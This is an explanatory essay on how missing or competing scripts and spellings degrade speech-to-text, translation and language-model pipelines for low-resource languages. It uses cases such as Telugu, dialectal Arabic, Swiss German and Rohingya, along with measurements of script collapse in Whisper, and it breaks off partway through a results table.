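# Why speech and language pipelines lose reliability for low-resource languages without a standard script or spelling

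## What the stages do and what it means to lack a standard script or spelling

A speech and language pipeline is a chain of separate computer systems that lets a person speak in one language and get back a translation or an answer. A typical chain has a speech recogniser, which turns the recording into text; a translator, which turns that text into another language, often English; and a large language model, which writes a reply to the text. A speech synthesiser may then read the reply aloud. Engineers also call the pipeline a cascade and each system in it a stage. A developer can train each stage on whatever data exist for that stage alone, which helps when data are scarce. For this reason, *Mitigating Structural Noise in Low-Resource S2TT* (2026), a paper on translating Nepali speech into English, prefers a cascade to a single system that does everything.

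For a language with little training data and no agreed way of writing, the pipeline can fail even when each stage scores reasonably well on its own test. Investigators tend to confuse three possible causes. The recogniser may have identified the wrong words. It may have identified the right words but spelled them differently from the reference transcript. Or its output may be readable to a person but still cause errors in the next stage.

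### One question, stage by stage

Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues (2026), in *VākQA*, collected 2,001 spoken questions in Telugu, a language of southern India, from quiz videos on YouTube. One of them asks what causes ringworm. In Latin letters it runs *tāmara vēṭi valla kalugutumdi?*

The recogniser receives the audio, typically four or five seconds long, and returns a string of Telugu characters. For this question it returned *sāmar vēṭa valla kalugutumdi?* Two of the four words were off by a sound or two, and the question no longer made sense. Akkiraju and colleagues translate the result as "Is Samar caused by hunting?"

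If the pipeline includes a translator, it takes that string and returns a sentence in the target language. This example didn't use one, but a faithful translator would have returned fluent English close to the gloss, with no sign that the question was damaged.

The language model receives text and returns text. Here, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash worked directly from the Telugu transcript and returned "heat". When given the correct human transcript instead (an oracle input), it returned "fungus". The ringworm question is an unusually bad case, since speech recognition did not change the answer's score for most questions in the set.

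A synthesiser receives the written answer and returns audio. It would have spoken "heat" as clearly as "fungus". Synthesis also has its own faults. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (Moore, Asare and colleagues, 2026) describes KasaHealth, a live health service for young people in Ghana that chains a recogniser, a language model and a synthesiser in Twi, Dagbani and Ewe. Fifty people tested it, and 58% rated the synthetic speech good or excellent. The main complaint was that the Twi voice stretched its vowels, so *anaa* came out as *anaaaaa*.

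Only the recogniser has the recording. *DASHA* (2026), a study of doctor–patient conversations in mixed Hindi and English, states that each module works on the output of the one before it and cannot recover what that one lost. A language model can only guess at the lost content from context, though it may guess well. People later in the pipeline have the same problem. In *CataractBot* (2024), a chatbot for eye patients transcribed spoken questions in Indian languages and translated them into English for medical experts to check. The experts received only the English and had trouble deciphering some of it.

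### Script, orthography and "low-resource"

A script is a set of characters, such as Latin, Arabic or Devanagari. An orthography is the set of conventions for writing a particular language in a script. It covers how to spell words and where one word ends and the next begins. English and French share a script but have different orthographies.

Speakers of English or Spanish can take a standard script and spelling for granted because schools, ministries and publishers have enforced them for generations. Most languages have had no such enforcement. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (Lau, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are more than 7,000 spoken languages but only about 200 countries to do language planning, so many people have never learned to read or write their mother tongue.

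A low-resource language is one with little recorded speech, transcribed speech or digital text to train on, though the literature uses the term more loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers and found that their definitions drew on four things: the social and political position of the language, the people and devices available to it, the data and tools that already exist, and how much say its speakers have in what gets built. Lack of labelled data was the most common criterion, at about 40%. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) treats low-resource status as a state that a language can leave, and gives Arabic as an example of one that has.

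Nothing in any of these definitions requires the writing to be unstable. That is a separate matter, and it takes at least four forms.

### Four kinds of unstable writing

**Several competing scripts.** Punjabi speakers in India mostly write in Gurmukhi, and those in Pakistan in Shahmukhi, a form of the Arabic script. Many people in both countries type in Latin letters. Linguists call the use of more than one writing system for a single language digraphia. Konkani, spoken on India's west coast, is written in Devanagari, Latin and Kannada letters, and Rohingya also has several rival scripts. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (2026), on models that process images and text, criticizes the usual benchmarks for giving each language exactly one script. According to the paper, a model scoring 85% on Punjabi in Gurmukhi may drop to 69% on the same content in Shahmukhi, a difference that a single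 score for Punjabi would hide.

**One script without agreed spelling.** Modern Standard Arabic has a fixed spelling, but it is nobody's first language, and the dialects people speak have no standard spelling. *The Arabic Generality Score* (2025) gives the example of the Standard Arabic word for "heart", which begins with a *q* that people in Beirut pronounce as a catch in the throat. A writer there may spell the word as it sounds or keep the historical *q*. Longer words can have many more spellings, and *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) reproduces a list of more than twenty for one Egyptian word meaning "he does not say it", all found by a Google search in 2017.

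*Exploiting Dialect Identification in Automatic Dialectal Text Normalization* (2024) holds that, apart from typos, no spelling of a dialect word is truly incorrect. This is right in that no authority sets the spelling, but some spelling differences still change the meaning. The guidelines in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* warn writers about a word that means "asked" with a hamza, a small mark for the glottal stop, and "leaked" without it. A scorer for dialectal Arabic therefore has to accept most spelling differences but catch the few that change the word.

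**Loanwords and mixed-language speech can be spelled in more than one way.** The reference answer to the ringworm question uses *phamgas*, the English word "fungus" in Telugu letters. Other reference answers in the same collection also borrow from English, and Akkiraju and colleagues did not check whether automatic graders treat these loanwords and the native Telugu words alike. Health services constantly face this problem. Moore and colleagues report English health terms that have no equivalent in the Ghanaian languages of KasaHealth. When a speaker uses such a term in a Twi sentence, a transcriber can keep the English spelling or write the term as it sounds, so two careful transcribers may well differ.

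Spelling varies widely in chat writing. In Arabizi, which is Arabic typed in Latin letters and digits, *7abibi*, *7bbi*, *7abebe* and *7bibi* are all spellings of the same endearment, according to *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026). One spelling can also stand for different words, as *matar* can mean either "airport" or "rain".

**Different encodings of text that looks the same.** Computers store text as numbers. The Unicode standard assigns these numbers to characters, and it often allows more than one sequence for the same visible letter. The word for "child" in Yorùbá, a major language of Nigeria, is *ọmọ*. A keyboard may produce each *ọ* as one character (U+1ECD) or as a plain *o* followed by a combining dot (U+0323), so the word can have three characters or five. The two versions look the same, but a program that compares the raw sequences will treat them as different words.

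Unicode defines a procedure, normalisation, that converts such equivalents to a single form, and any scoring script should run it first. But normalisation does not merge all letters that look alike. For example, it keeps the Arabic letter *yeh* separate from the Persian one because Unicode treats them as distinct letters, even though they look identical at the start or in the middle of a word.

### What word error rate counts

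The standard score for a recogniser is word error rate, or WER. A program lines up the recogniser's output with a human transcript, the reference, so that turning one into the other takes as few changes as possible. It then counts the changes:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number of words in the reference. For the ringworm question:

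| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | tāmara | vēṭi | valla | kalugutumdi |
| Recogniser | sāmar | vēṭa | valla | kalugutumdi |
| Counted as | substitution | substitution | correct | correct |

There are two substitutions and nothing else, so WER is (2 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 50%.

Norwegian has two official written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. Lau and colleagues give the same line about song and harp-playing in Bokmål (*Har jeg dekket meg med sang og harpespill*) and Nynorsk (*Har eg dekt meg med song og harpespel*), and four of the eight words differ. If the reference is in one standard and the recogniser writes the other, WER is again 50%, although every word is right. A score of 50% can therefore mean that the question is gone or that nothing is wrong, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

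Karita, Sproat and Ishikawa (2023), in *Lenient Evaluation of Japanese Speech Recognition*, observe that word error rate (WER) compares spellings rather than words. If a system outputs *adviser* where the reference transcript has *advisor*, that counts as a full error. This hardly matters in English, because such pairs are few and a clean-up script can handle them. They think the problem can't be ignored in Japanese, where most words have several spellings, and they propose a score that accepts valid respellings.

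Lau and colleagues measured the size of the effect in Norwegian by testing a recogniser trained on Bokmål on two public collections. Its WER was 23.8% on the mostly Bokmål collection and 49.1% on the mostly Nynorsk one. Deletions and insertions barely changed, but substitutions rose from 10% to 35%. When the researchers read through the substitutions, they found that most were Bokmål spellings of the right word. The two collections also differ in content and recording, so some of the gap may have other causes, but the small change in deletions and insertions makes spelling the most likely cause.

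WER can also exceed 100%, because insertions have no ceiling while N stays fixed. Suppose the reference has four words and the recogniser produces ten, none of them right. That is four substitutions and six insertions, and WER is 10 / 4, or 250%. This happens in practice. Moore and colleagues tried several recognisers on Bible recordings, and Gemma 3n, a small general-purpose model from Google, reached 344% on Dagbani by generating text unrelated to the speech. (They averaged the scores of 50 separate recordings, a method that lets a few runaway outputs pull the figure up.)

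Character error rate, or CER, is the same calculation on characters. It reduces the penalty for a spelling variant but doesn't remove it. It also doesn't require the scorer to decide where words end, which helps with languages like Japanese that are written without spaces between words. However, CER can make a serious error look small. In the Latin transliteration above, the recogniser got 3 of the 26 letters in the ringworm question wrong, a CER of about 12%.

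Translation has its own scores. BLEU measures how many of the word sequences in the output, usually one to four words long, also appear in a reference translation, and it penalizes output that is too short. chrF does much the same with short sequences of characters, so a word with one wrong letter still gets partial credit. The common variant chrF++ adds single words and word pairs. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It takes the source sentence, the translation and usually a reference, and estimates how a person would rate the translation.

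BLEU, chrF++ and COMET scores are not on the same scale. *Konkani LLM* (Fernandes and Patkar, 2026) tested models on translating 200 Konkani sentences into English. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, scored 7 on BLEU, 28 on chrF++ and 57 on COMET for the same output, so a COMET score in the fifties does not mean that a translation is reasonably good. The metrics can also rank systems differently. *NaijaS2ST* (Maltais, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained one model in two ways to translate English speech into Nigerian Pidgin. Training on Pidgin alone scored higher on a version of COMET for African languages (61.4 against 42.6), but training on several Nigerian languages together scored higher on chrF++ (15.3 against 6.1).

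BLEU and chrF compare spelled forms, just as WER does. Spelling variation affects these scores less when the pipeline translates into English, because the English reference has settled spelling. When it translates into a language without standard spelling, a good translation can lose points for spelling words differently from the reference.

### Scarce data and unstable writing are separate problems

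Japanese has plenty of data, but its written forms vary. Karita and colleagues trained their main recogniser on 25,000 hours of speech and still found that between 2 and 3 percentage points of its character error rate (CER) came from valid alternative spellings. Researchers call Telugu and Nepali low-resource, but both languages have an established script and conventional spelling. Korean has neither problem to a serious degree.

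Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, found that a single wrong character in a transcript could change the question and spoil the model's answer. This probably happens in other languages too. But Korean has settled spelling, so almost any mismatch between transcript and reference is a real recognition error, and the study is of little use to a developer whose transcripts are full of harmless variants. The Japanese results do show how much of an error rate can be due to spelling, but they come from a system with far more training data than most languages will ever have. Karita and colleagues also note that Japanese words do have definitely wrong spellings, whereas writers of dialectal Arabic can spell more or less as they like as long as the message gets across.

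Scarce data and the lack of a standard script or spelling make each other worse. If a word occurs twenty times in a small collection and writers spell it ten ways, a model gets about two examples of each form. Taiwanese Southern Min is an extreme case. Its writers use Chinese characters, at least two systems of Latin letters, or a mixture, and this variation persisted in early 2025 despite a government standard introduced from 2007. The language's section of Common Voice, a volunteer-built speech collection, holds 21 hours of audio, but Lau and colleagues found that less than half of it is speech. Its contributors knew that some volunteers could read only characters and others only Latin letters, so they printed every prompt in both. The volunteers read each prompt aloud once, so every word they spoke appears twice in the transcript.

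## Choosing a script and spelling before collecting data

A speech recogniser reproduces the script and spelling of its training transcripts. A team that later chooses a different script or spelling must correct every transcript by hand or write a program to convert them.

When a team has to choose a script and spelling depends on how it records speech. *Guidelines for sentence and prompt collection*, by CLEAR Global, a non-profit that works on language access in emergencies, distinguishes between sentences that volunteers read aloud exactly as written and open questions or pictures that they talk about freely. The team needs a spelling before the first recording if volunteers read sentences, but can wait until transcription starts if they speak freely.

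Transcribers can spell as they please, follow one convention designed for the purpose, write in a related language that already has a standard, or write down the sounds.

### Free spelling

Free spelling is the easiest way to start because transcribers need no training, and their text looks like the messages people send. But it splits already scarce data among different spellings of the same word.

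If a word occurs 12 times in the recordings and the transcribers spell it three ways, there might be only 6, 4 and 2 examples of each spelling. If ten words in a sentence have two accepted spellings each, there are 2^10, or 1,024, correct ways to write the sentence. Few writers are consistent enough to use only one of them. According to *A Large Scale Corpus of Gulf Arabic* (2016), people writing dialectal Arabic are often inconsistent even within their own writing. *Curras + Baladi* (2022), on Palestinian and Lebanese text, adds that one person may spell a word two ways in the same sentence.

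This variation also affects which word the recogniser picks. A recogniser gives each possible text a probability and outputs the most probable one it finds. Training pushes those probabilities towards the proportions in the transcripts. Even when the audio leaves no doubt about the word, the three spellings will get roughly 50%, 33% and 17%. Now suppose the audio is less clear. The recogniser gives the right word 60% in total, and the other 40% goes to a similar-sounding word that everyone spells the same way:

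| Candidate | Probability |
|---|---|
| Right word, commonest spelling | 0.60 × 6/12 = 0.30 |
| Right word, second spelling | 0.60 × 4/12 = 0.20 |
| Right word, rarest spelling | 0.60 × 2/12 = 0.10 |
| Wrong word, only spelling | 0.40 |

The recogniser outputs the wrong word, although the right one has a higher total probability across its spellings. So inconsistent spelling in the training data can cause real recognition errors, and can also lead a scorer to count correct words as wrong.

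If each word in a ten-word sentence has two equally common spellings, no single written version can get a probability above 1/1,024, about 0.1%, however clear the speech. A service that asks callers to repeat themselves whenever that probability is low would do so needlessly. Many recognisers also keep only a few candidate sentences as they process a recording. If a recogniser keeps eight, three words with two spellings each are enough to fill all eight places with spelling variants of the same sentence, which removes the candidates with different words.

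This estimate is calculated rather than measured, and it probably overstates the damage. Most recognisers now build words from letters or short letter sequences, so much of what a model learns from one spelling also applies to another with mostly the same letters. One spelling is also usually far more common than the rest.

The translator has a similar problem with its vocabulary, a fixed list of text units that its developers compile by counting the training text. Frequent words get a unit of their own, and the system splits rarer words into fragments. Suppose the cut-off is ten occurrences. With one spelling, the word that occurs 12 times gets a unit. With three spellings, none of the forms does, and the translator has to piece the word together from fragments that also occur in unrelated words. It also has to learn the meaning three times, from 6, 4 and 2 examples. (Real vocabularies come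 from a more gradual merging of frequent letter sequences, but frequency decides there too.)

Free spelling is more useful when a team collects it on purpose. *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2020) presents a collection of the Latin spellings that people use for words in 12 languages, each linked to the same word in native script. A developer can use such a list to treat the variants as one word.

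### One imposed convention

The best-known convention of this kind is CODA, the Conventional Orthography for Dialectal Arabic, which gives each dialect word exactly one written form (*Normalized Orthography for Tunisian Arabic*, 2024). Researchers proposed it in 2012, at first mainly for Egyptian Arabic, and others extended it to Palestinian, Tunisian, Algerian and Gulf Arabic. A 2018 version unified the separate guidelines for all dialects.

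An Arabic word's root consonants carry its basic meaning. *ZAEBUC-Spoken* (2024) sets out CODA's core rule, which is to spell a dialect word with the root consonants of the related Standard Arabic word, even where the dialect pronounces them differently. For example, Lebanese speakers usually say the word for "a lot" with a *t*, whereas Standard Arabic has a *th*. People write it both ways, but CODA requires the *th*. Likewise, people in Beirut say *zghiri* for "small", but CODA replaces the *z* with the *s*-like consonant of the Standard Arabic word. CODA keeps the dialect's grammar, though it writes negation and indirect-object pronouns as separate words.

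Under CODA, the word with 6, 4 and 2 examples in different spellings has 12 examples in one spelling. *The Arabic Generality Score* credits CODA with making the data less sparse in this way. Dialects that pronounce a word differently can also share its spelling, so recordings from one city may help a recogniser in another. *Curras + Baladi* applied the Palestinian guidelines to Lebanese text because the two dialects are similar.

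CODA moves spelling away from pronunciation, which is a disadvantage for speech recognition. The letter for *th* can stand for a *t* or an *s* in Lebanese, so a recogniser with few hours of audio has to learn word by word where it is used. Loanwords are also difficult to spell because they have no Standard Arabic root to copy. *Exploiting Dialect Identification in Automatic Dialectal Text Normalization* identifies foreign words as a particular challenge.

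CODA also differs from what people write. In a collection that pairs ordinary text in five dialects with its CODA version, changing *t* to *th* was among the ten most frequent corrections. According to *ZAEBUC-Spoken*, annotators before it had used CODA only on text, not to transcribe a speech collection. The argument that CODA helps recognisers is good, but researchers have had little time to test it.

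CODA works because nearly all Arabic speakers have some familiarity with Standard Arabic. A language whose speakers don't know a related standard language needs some other basis for its spelling rules.

### Writing in a related standard language

Around five million people speak Swiss German, a family of dialects that differ from Standard German in sounds, vocabulary and grammar. They rarely write it in formal settings. Developers therefore often train the recogniser to take in dialect and write Standard German. *Swiss Parliaments Corpus* (2020) gives this example, about a skier who came sixth in the downhill:

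| | |
|---|---|
| Spoken | Ide Abfahrt hetter de sächsti Platz beleit |
| Written | In der Abfahrt belegte er den sechsten Platz |

The dialect sentence has a two-part verb, *hetter … beleit* (roughly "has he … taken"), while the Standard German sentence has the single word *belegte*. Respelling can't turn one sentence into the other, so the paper treats the task as speech translation between two similar languages.

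The main advantage of an established written standard is that the later stages of the pipeline already work with it. *SDS-200* (2022) prefers Standard German because many tools can process it. Settled spelling also removes most of the fragmentation that comes from writing one word in several ways.

Using Standard German as the written form also makes data easier to collect, because nobody has to transcribe dialect. Some local parliaments debate in dialect and publish full records in Standard German, so *Swiss Parliaments Corpus* had a potential source of more than 4,000 hours of raw recordings. For *SDS-200*, almost 4,000 people recorded Standard German sentences in their own dialects. *STT4SG-350* (2023) used the same method to collect 343 hours, split roughly equally among all the dialect regions. Its test set uses the same sentences in every region, so a gap between two regions' scores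 can't come from one having harder sentences.

However, errors become harder to identify because the reference is only one of several good translations. If the recogniser wrote *Er belegte in der Abfahrt den sechsten Platz*, the meaning would be exactly right, but the WER would be 50% (two words inserted and two deleted, out of eight). *STT4SG-350* reports BLEU, but BLEU also penalises a different word order.

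The reference texts may differ from what was said. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) notes that the parliamentary text consists of official minutes from the Canton of Bern, which a program matched to the audio. Minutes are written for readers, so a clerk may tidy up or shorten what a speaker said, and a recogniser trained on them may learn to do the same. That might suit a news summary, but it is risky in a clinic, where a dropped hesitation or repetition can matter. There is also no dialect transcript, so a reviewer who finds a wrong word has to listen to the audio to tell whether the system misheard the speech or mistranslated it.

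The method depends on a standard language that is close to the spoken one and that the people using the text can read. Switzerland has such a language, but many communities don't.

### A phonetic form

Transcribers can also write down what they hear, either in the International Phonetic Alphabet or in a familiar script with one letter for each sound. They can then write any word, including a loanword, without knowing its history. The close match between letters and sounds should also make it easier to train a recogniser on little audio.

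A strictly phonetic writing system brings back the variation it was supposed to remove, because people pronounce words differently. The word for "cyclone" is *tuan* in Rohingya and *tu-en* in neighbouring Chittagonian, and accents within a language differ in the same way. Few people read phonetic transcription, and there is hardly any text in it for training a translation or language model.

Phonetic transcription makes more sense as a second layer alongside the spelling. In Arabic, researchers can use CODA spelling to identify the word and CAPHI, an inventory of sound symbols, to record how a particular dialect pronounces it.

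Borrowing the national script is a common compromise. *Oral to Web* (2026) covers 42 minority languages of Bangladesh and has a field for Bengali-script text. That field can hold either the original Bangla prompt or the minority language written in Bengali letters. A developer has to separate the two before training on the field, or the recogniser might learn to output Bangla words for speech in another language.

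### When the stages follow different conventions

Each stage of a pipeline takes its script and spelling conventions from its own training text, and different people usually collected these texts for different purposes. The conventions can therefore conflict between stages even before the pipeline is used.

*Curras + Baladi* gives two spellings of the Lebanese word for "I tell you", *balkn* and *bqlkwn* (in a letter-for-letter Latin rendering), both of which CODA replaces with *bqlkn*. If a recogniser trained on CODA transcripts writes *bqlkn*, it matches the CODA reference and WER is zero. But a translator trained on everyday messages may have seen only the other two spellings. It might still work out the word from its parts, but if it doesn't, the team will find a bad translation and no recognition error to explain it.

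A language model later in the pipeline may add another mismatch. For example, if most of its training text in the language is romanised chat, it may handle the recogniser's native-script output less well.

The mismatch can also be in the encoding. *Exploring CTC Based End-to-End Techniques for Myanmar Speech Recognition* (2021) built a collection of nearly 26 hours of Burmese speech, mostly from weather and television news. Some of the transcripts were in Unicode and others in Zawgyi, an older font encoding that uses many of the same code numbers for different characters. Unicode normalisation doesn't repair this, because the Zawgyi text already consists of valid codes. The paper used one program to detect Zawgyi and another to convert it before training. Without this step, the recogniser could have learned to produce both encodings, and a translator trained on Unicode would have received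 nonsense for some correctly recognised sentences.

A team can check for these faults before it records anything. Someone writes a few hundred sentences in the planned convention, and the team runs them through the translator and the language model. The team then repeats the test with the same sentences in the spelling those systems were trained on. Since the test involves no audio, any drop in quality comes from the convention.

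If there is a drop, the team can pick another convention, retrain the later stages on converted text, or put a converter between the stages. Some conversions are much easier than others. When converting CODA to everyday Lebanese spelling, a program can change most *th* letters to *t* by rule, but the reverse takes a dictionary because many *t*s are also *t* in CODA. It is therefore safer to store transcripts in a form that keeps more distinctions, even if the pipeline doesn't need them yet.

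### Rohingya

Between 1.8 and 2.8 million people speak Rohingya, the language of a people from western Myanmar, many of whom now live in refugee camps in Bangladesh. Kemp, Castillejo and two colleagues, all at CLEAR Global, use it as their main example of a language that requires decisions no automated benchmark can make, in *How human input can help NLP research meet real-world needs in emergencies* (LT4CPR workshop, 2026). The questions they leave open include which script the speech recogniser should write, where a spelling standard should come from when none exists, and what counts as a correct transcript when legitimate spellings differ.

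GloQur's *Qur'an translation of the week #217* describes three scripts for Rohingya. Writers first used the Perso-Arabic script without fixed rules, and a standard based on it was proposed in 1975. In 1985 Mohammad Hanif, a religious scholar and teacher, devised the script now called Hanifi Rohingya. A Latin system came later. According to Rohingya Khobor's *Rohingya language*, Hanifi failed because it was hard to use on computers, whereas the Latin system, Rohingyalish, uses letters that every keyboard has. Hanifi has become easier to use on computers since Unicode added it in June 2018.

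CLEAR Global's *Learning review of language inclusion in the Rohingya response* (2023), which draws on years of research in the camps, describes Rohingya as having no widely used script. This makes it doubtful that the language now primarily uses Hanifi, as Wikitongues' *Shahida speaking Rohingya* (2020) claims.

Nobody seems to have counted the readers of each script used for Rohingya. *The language lesson* (Hasan, 2018) reports the best evidence on reading in general, a survey of 407 adults in the largest refugee camp in August 2018. Sixty-six percent said they could not read or write in any language, and comprehension tests broadly confirmed this. Two-thirds still preferred written information to be in Rohingya. The survey team wrote its questions in Rohingya using Bengali letters so that interviewers would read them out the same way each time, but this does not show that refugees could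 have read them. The survey is also eight years old and left out the other camps.

These figures count against the Swiss solution. Only 39% of those surveyed understood a simple spoken message in Bangla, the obvious related standard, and 27% understood one in Burmese. For written information, people's second choice after Rohingya was Burmese, by more than two to one over Bangla or English, although they read all three about equally well. Hasan suggests this preference may reflect a wish to keep a connection with Myanmar and a claim to belong there. Rohingya speakers might not welcome a recogniser that wrote Bangla, even if aid agencies in Bangladesh found it convenient.

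Low literacy also affects the choice of script. If callers speak and hear a spoken reply, they never see the transcript, so the team could choose whichever script the translator handles best. But the people who transcribe the training recordings and check the output still have to be able to use that script. Asking volunteers to read sentences aloud would exclude most of the adults in that survey, so the team would need to record spontaneous speech and have a small group of literate people transcribe it. The recogniser would then reproduce that group's spelling habits.

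Kemp and colleagues don't say who should set a standard, but they insist that speakers take part in the decision. One candidate is the Rohingya Language Council. Its press release with Bezoku, *Memorandum of Understanding between the Rohingya Language Council (RLC) and Bezoku*, announced a partnership with that company, which builds language technology, and presented Hanifi's place in Unicode as a milestone. The press release doesn't show whether people in the camps accept the council's choice. Hasan called for more research and for consultation with the refugees.

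*Orthographies*, a University of North Texas guide for people documenting languages, warns that a community may take years to accept spelling rules, even ones its own members wrote. Spelling and script are visible signs of belonging. The Lamkang, for instance, are predominantly Christian and write in Latin letters. According to the guide, a script they associate with another religion would be unlikely to succeed.

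A voice service in a refugee camp can't wait years for a community standard. The guide advises linguists to transcribe consistently and to make clear that their transcription is a working form that others can convert to such a standard. The same approach lets a team start recording without claiming to have settled how Rohingya should be written. The working form could still become the standard just because the software produces it.

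A spelling in a transcript is correct if it follows the imposed convention or, where spelling is free, if it is an accepted variant. Neither rule covers a transcriber who replaces the spoken word with one from another language. The Rohingya word for "danger" is *mosibot*, while Chittagonian speakers say *bifod-afod*. In a study cited in CLEAR Global's review, 74% of respondents said their organisations still used Chittagonian-speaking staff for day-to-day communication with Rohingya. If one of these staff transcribed a Rohingya warning and wrote *bifod-afod* for *mosibot*, an aid worker reading the English translation would lose nothing. But the transcript would be wrong as training data, because it would teach the recogniser to write a word that the speaker didn't say.

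## Checking that the recogniser writes in the intended script

A recogniser can identify roughly the right words and still write them in the wrong script. *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (Josh Talks, 2026) gives an example from a recorded phone call in which an Urdu speaker says *kar lo, kar lo* ("do it, do it"). Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script, but Scribe v2, a commercial recogniser from ElevenLabs, wrote the words in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. A Hindi reader would have followed most of it, but the scoring program matched none of it to the reference, and a few extra words raised the error rate to 108%.

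A recogniser can write in the wrong script even when the team has chosen its script carefully, because most teams with little data start from a large multilingual recogniser that someone else trained.

### Why a recogniser picks the wrong script

The best-documented case is Whisper, OpenAI's family of open recognisers. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio with text from the web. Its encoder turns the sound into numbers, and its decoder writes the text one small unit at a time. At each step the decoder gives every possible next unit a probability, based on the audio and the text so far. The text starts with a marker for the language, but Whisper has no marker for the script.

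The decoder therefore has to learn from examples which letters go with Bengali speech, and it had very few. The original training set contained 1.3 hours of Bengali speech with Bengali transcripts. It had 0.6 hours of transcribed speech for Georgian, 0.5 for Malayalam, and none for Pashto, Somali or Sindhi. By comparison, Hindi had 12 hours, Urdu 104, Tamil 136, Arabic 739 and English about 438,000. The set also included 1,988 hours of Bengali speech with English translations, so nearly all the text paired with Bengali speech was in Latin letters.

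With so few examples, Bengali letters start with a low probability, so the decoder may instead produce a more common script that can spell the same sounds. Latin is the most common script in the training text. Devanagari is a likely substitute for Indian languages that share sounds and words with Hindi, and Arabic is a likely substitute for Somali if the web data included Somali text in Arabic letters. Once the decoder has produced a few letters in one script, it becomes more likely to continue in that script. This explanation fits the results below, but the training text isn't public, so outsiders can't check it directly.

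Shim, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that a recogniser handles sound and script separately. In *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration*, they had Whisper transcribe the same Serbian recordings after a short Cyrillic prompt and after a Latin one. They averaged the decoder's internal activity for each script and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the difference while Whisper transcribed new recordings pushed the output towards the chosen script. The method also got Whisper to write Italian in Cyrillic, though the output was only 43% similar to the expected text. They could also predict the output script from activity in the decoder's first layer.

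### Script fidelity rate

Rahman (2026), in *Script collapse in multilingual ASR*, proposes a simple check, the script fidelity rate or SFR:

SFR = T / C

C is the number of characters in the output, excluding spaces, punctuation and invisible formatting characters. T is the number of those characters that belong to the intended script. A program can identify a character's script from its Unicode number, since Devanagari, for example, has its own block. The SFR for a test set is the average over its recordings. A team can compute SFR without reference transcripts, including on recordings from a live service.

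GDELT Project's *Transcribing 2.5M Hours Of TV News* reproduces a Hindi transcript that switches from Devanagari to Latin letters in the middle of a speech. The switch comes at the phrase *goli chalai thi* ("fired a shot"):

| Output | Devanagari characters | All counted characters | SFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| गोली चलाई थी | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| गोली चलाई thi | 8 | 11 | 73% |
| goli chalai thi | 0 | 13 | 0% |

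(Devanagari vowel signs count as characters, so the first word has four.)

A cruder test gives each recording a pass or fail. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026), a study of live dictation systems, counts a transcript as wrong-script if most of its letters belong to another writing system. The second line in the table would pass. The study treats wrong-script output as a formatting error rather than a recognition error, which is reasonable when the words are correct, but they are often wrong too.

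### How often recognisers collapse into another script

Rahman tested ten models on ten languages, using FLEURS, a public collection of recorded sentences read aloud. Seven of the models were versions of Whisper. The others were MMS-1B and SeamlessM4T-v2, both from Meta, and Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model that takes audio and written instructions. Of the 100 pairs of model and language, 21 had an SFR below 10%, which Rahman calls script collapse. One of these was Gemma 4 E2B on Urdu, and the other 20 involved Whisper, even though Rahman set Whisper's language marker correctly each time.

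Here are some of the results, as SFR in percent:

| | Urdu | Hindi | Bengali | Malayalam | Somali | Georgian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Whisper small | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Whisper medium | 99 | 98 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 94 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 100 | 96 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| MMS-1B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
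| Gemma 4 E2B | 6 | 94 | 89 | 64 | 100 | 20 |

Only 12 of the 100 pairs score between 10% and 90%, so the count of 21 hardly depends on the cutoff Rahman chose.

The substitute script varies with the language and model size. The two smallest versions of Whisper mostly wrote Hindi, Bengali and Georgian in Latin letters. Whisper large-v2 transcribed 92% of the Bengali recordings mainly in Devanagari and all the Somali ones in Arabic script, although Somali has used Latin letters since 1972.

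WER reveals little about which script the recogniser used. Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 113% on Bengali, which could mean that it wrote the wrong words or many of the right ones in the wrong script. Its SFR of 0.7% shows that hardly any of the output was in Bengali script.

Upgrading a model can lower SFR, as happened with Georgian. SFR rose to 94% with Whisper medium, fell to 41% with the larger large-v2, and recovered to 99.6% with large-v3. WER was above 68% for both large versions, so a team that looked only at WER could have missed the change. OpenAI hasn't documented what caused it.

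The 21% figure isn't an estimate of how often recognisers collapse in general, because Rahman chose six of the ten languages for which collapse seemed likely. Whisper's two smallest versions account for ten of the cases. Whisper large-v3 collapsed only on Malayalam, and MMS-1B and SeamlessM4T-v2 never collapsed.

### Naming the script in the prompt

Gemma 4 follows written instructions, so Rahman could try to fix the script by changing the prompt. The first prompt asked for a transcript in the original language of the speech, and the second named both the language and its script. With the second prompt, mean SFR across the ten languages rose from 71.2% to 97.7%, and SFR for Urdu rose from 6.5% to 97.0%.

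To see whether this helped the next stage, Rahman used NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, to translate both sets of transcripts into English. In the six languages that had started below 90% SFR, the translations gained 5.9 points of chrF on average. In the other four the gain was 0.6. These are the results for the six:

| | SFR before | SFR after | Change in WER (points) | Change in chrF (points) |
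|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 6.5% | 97.0% | −75.3 | +5.0 |
| Georgian | 19.5% | 93.0% | −43.4 | +13.5 |
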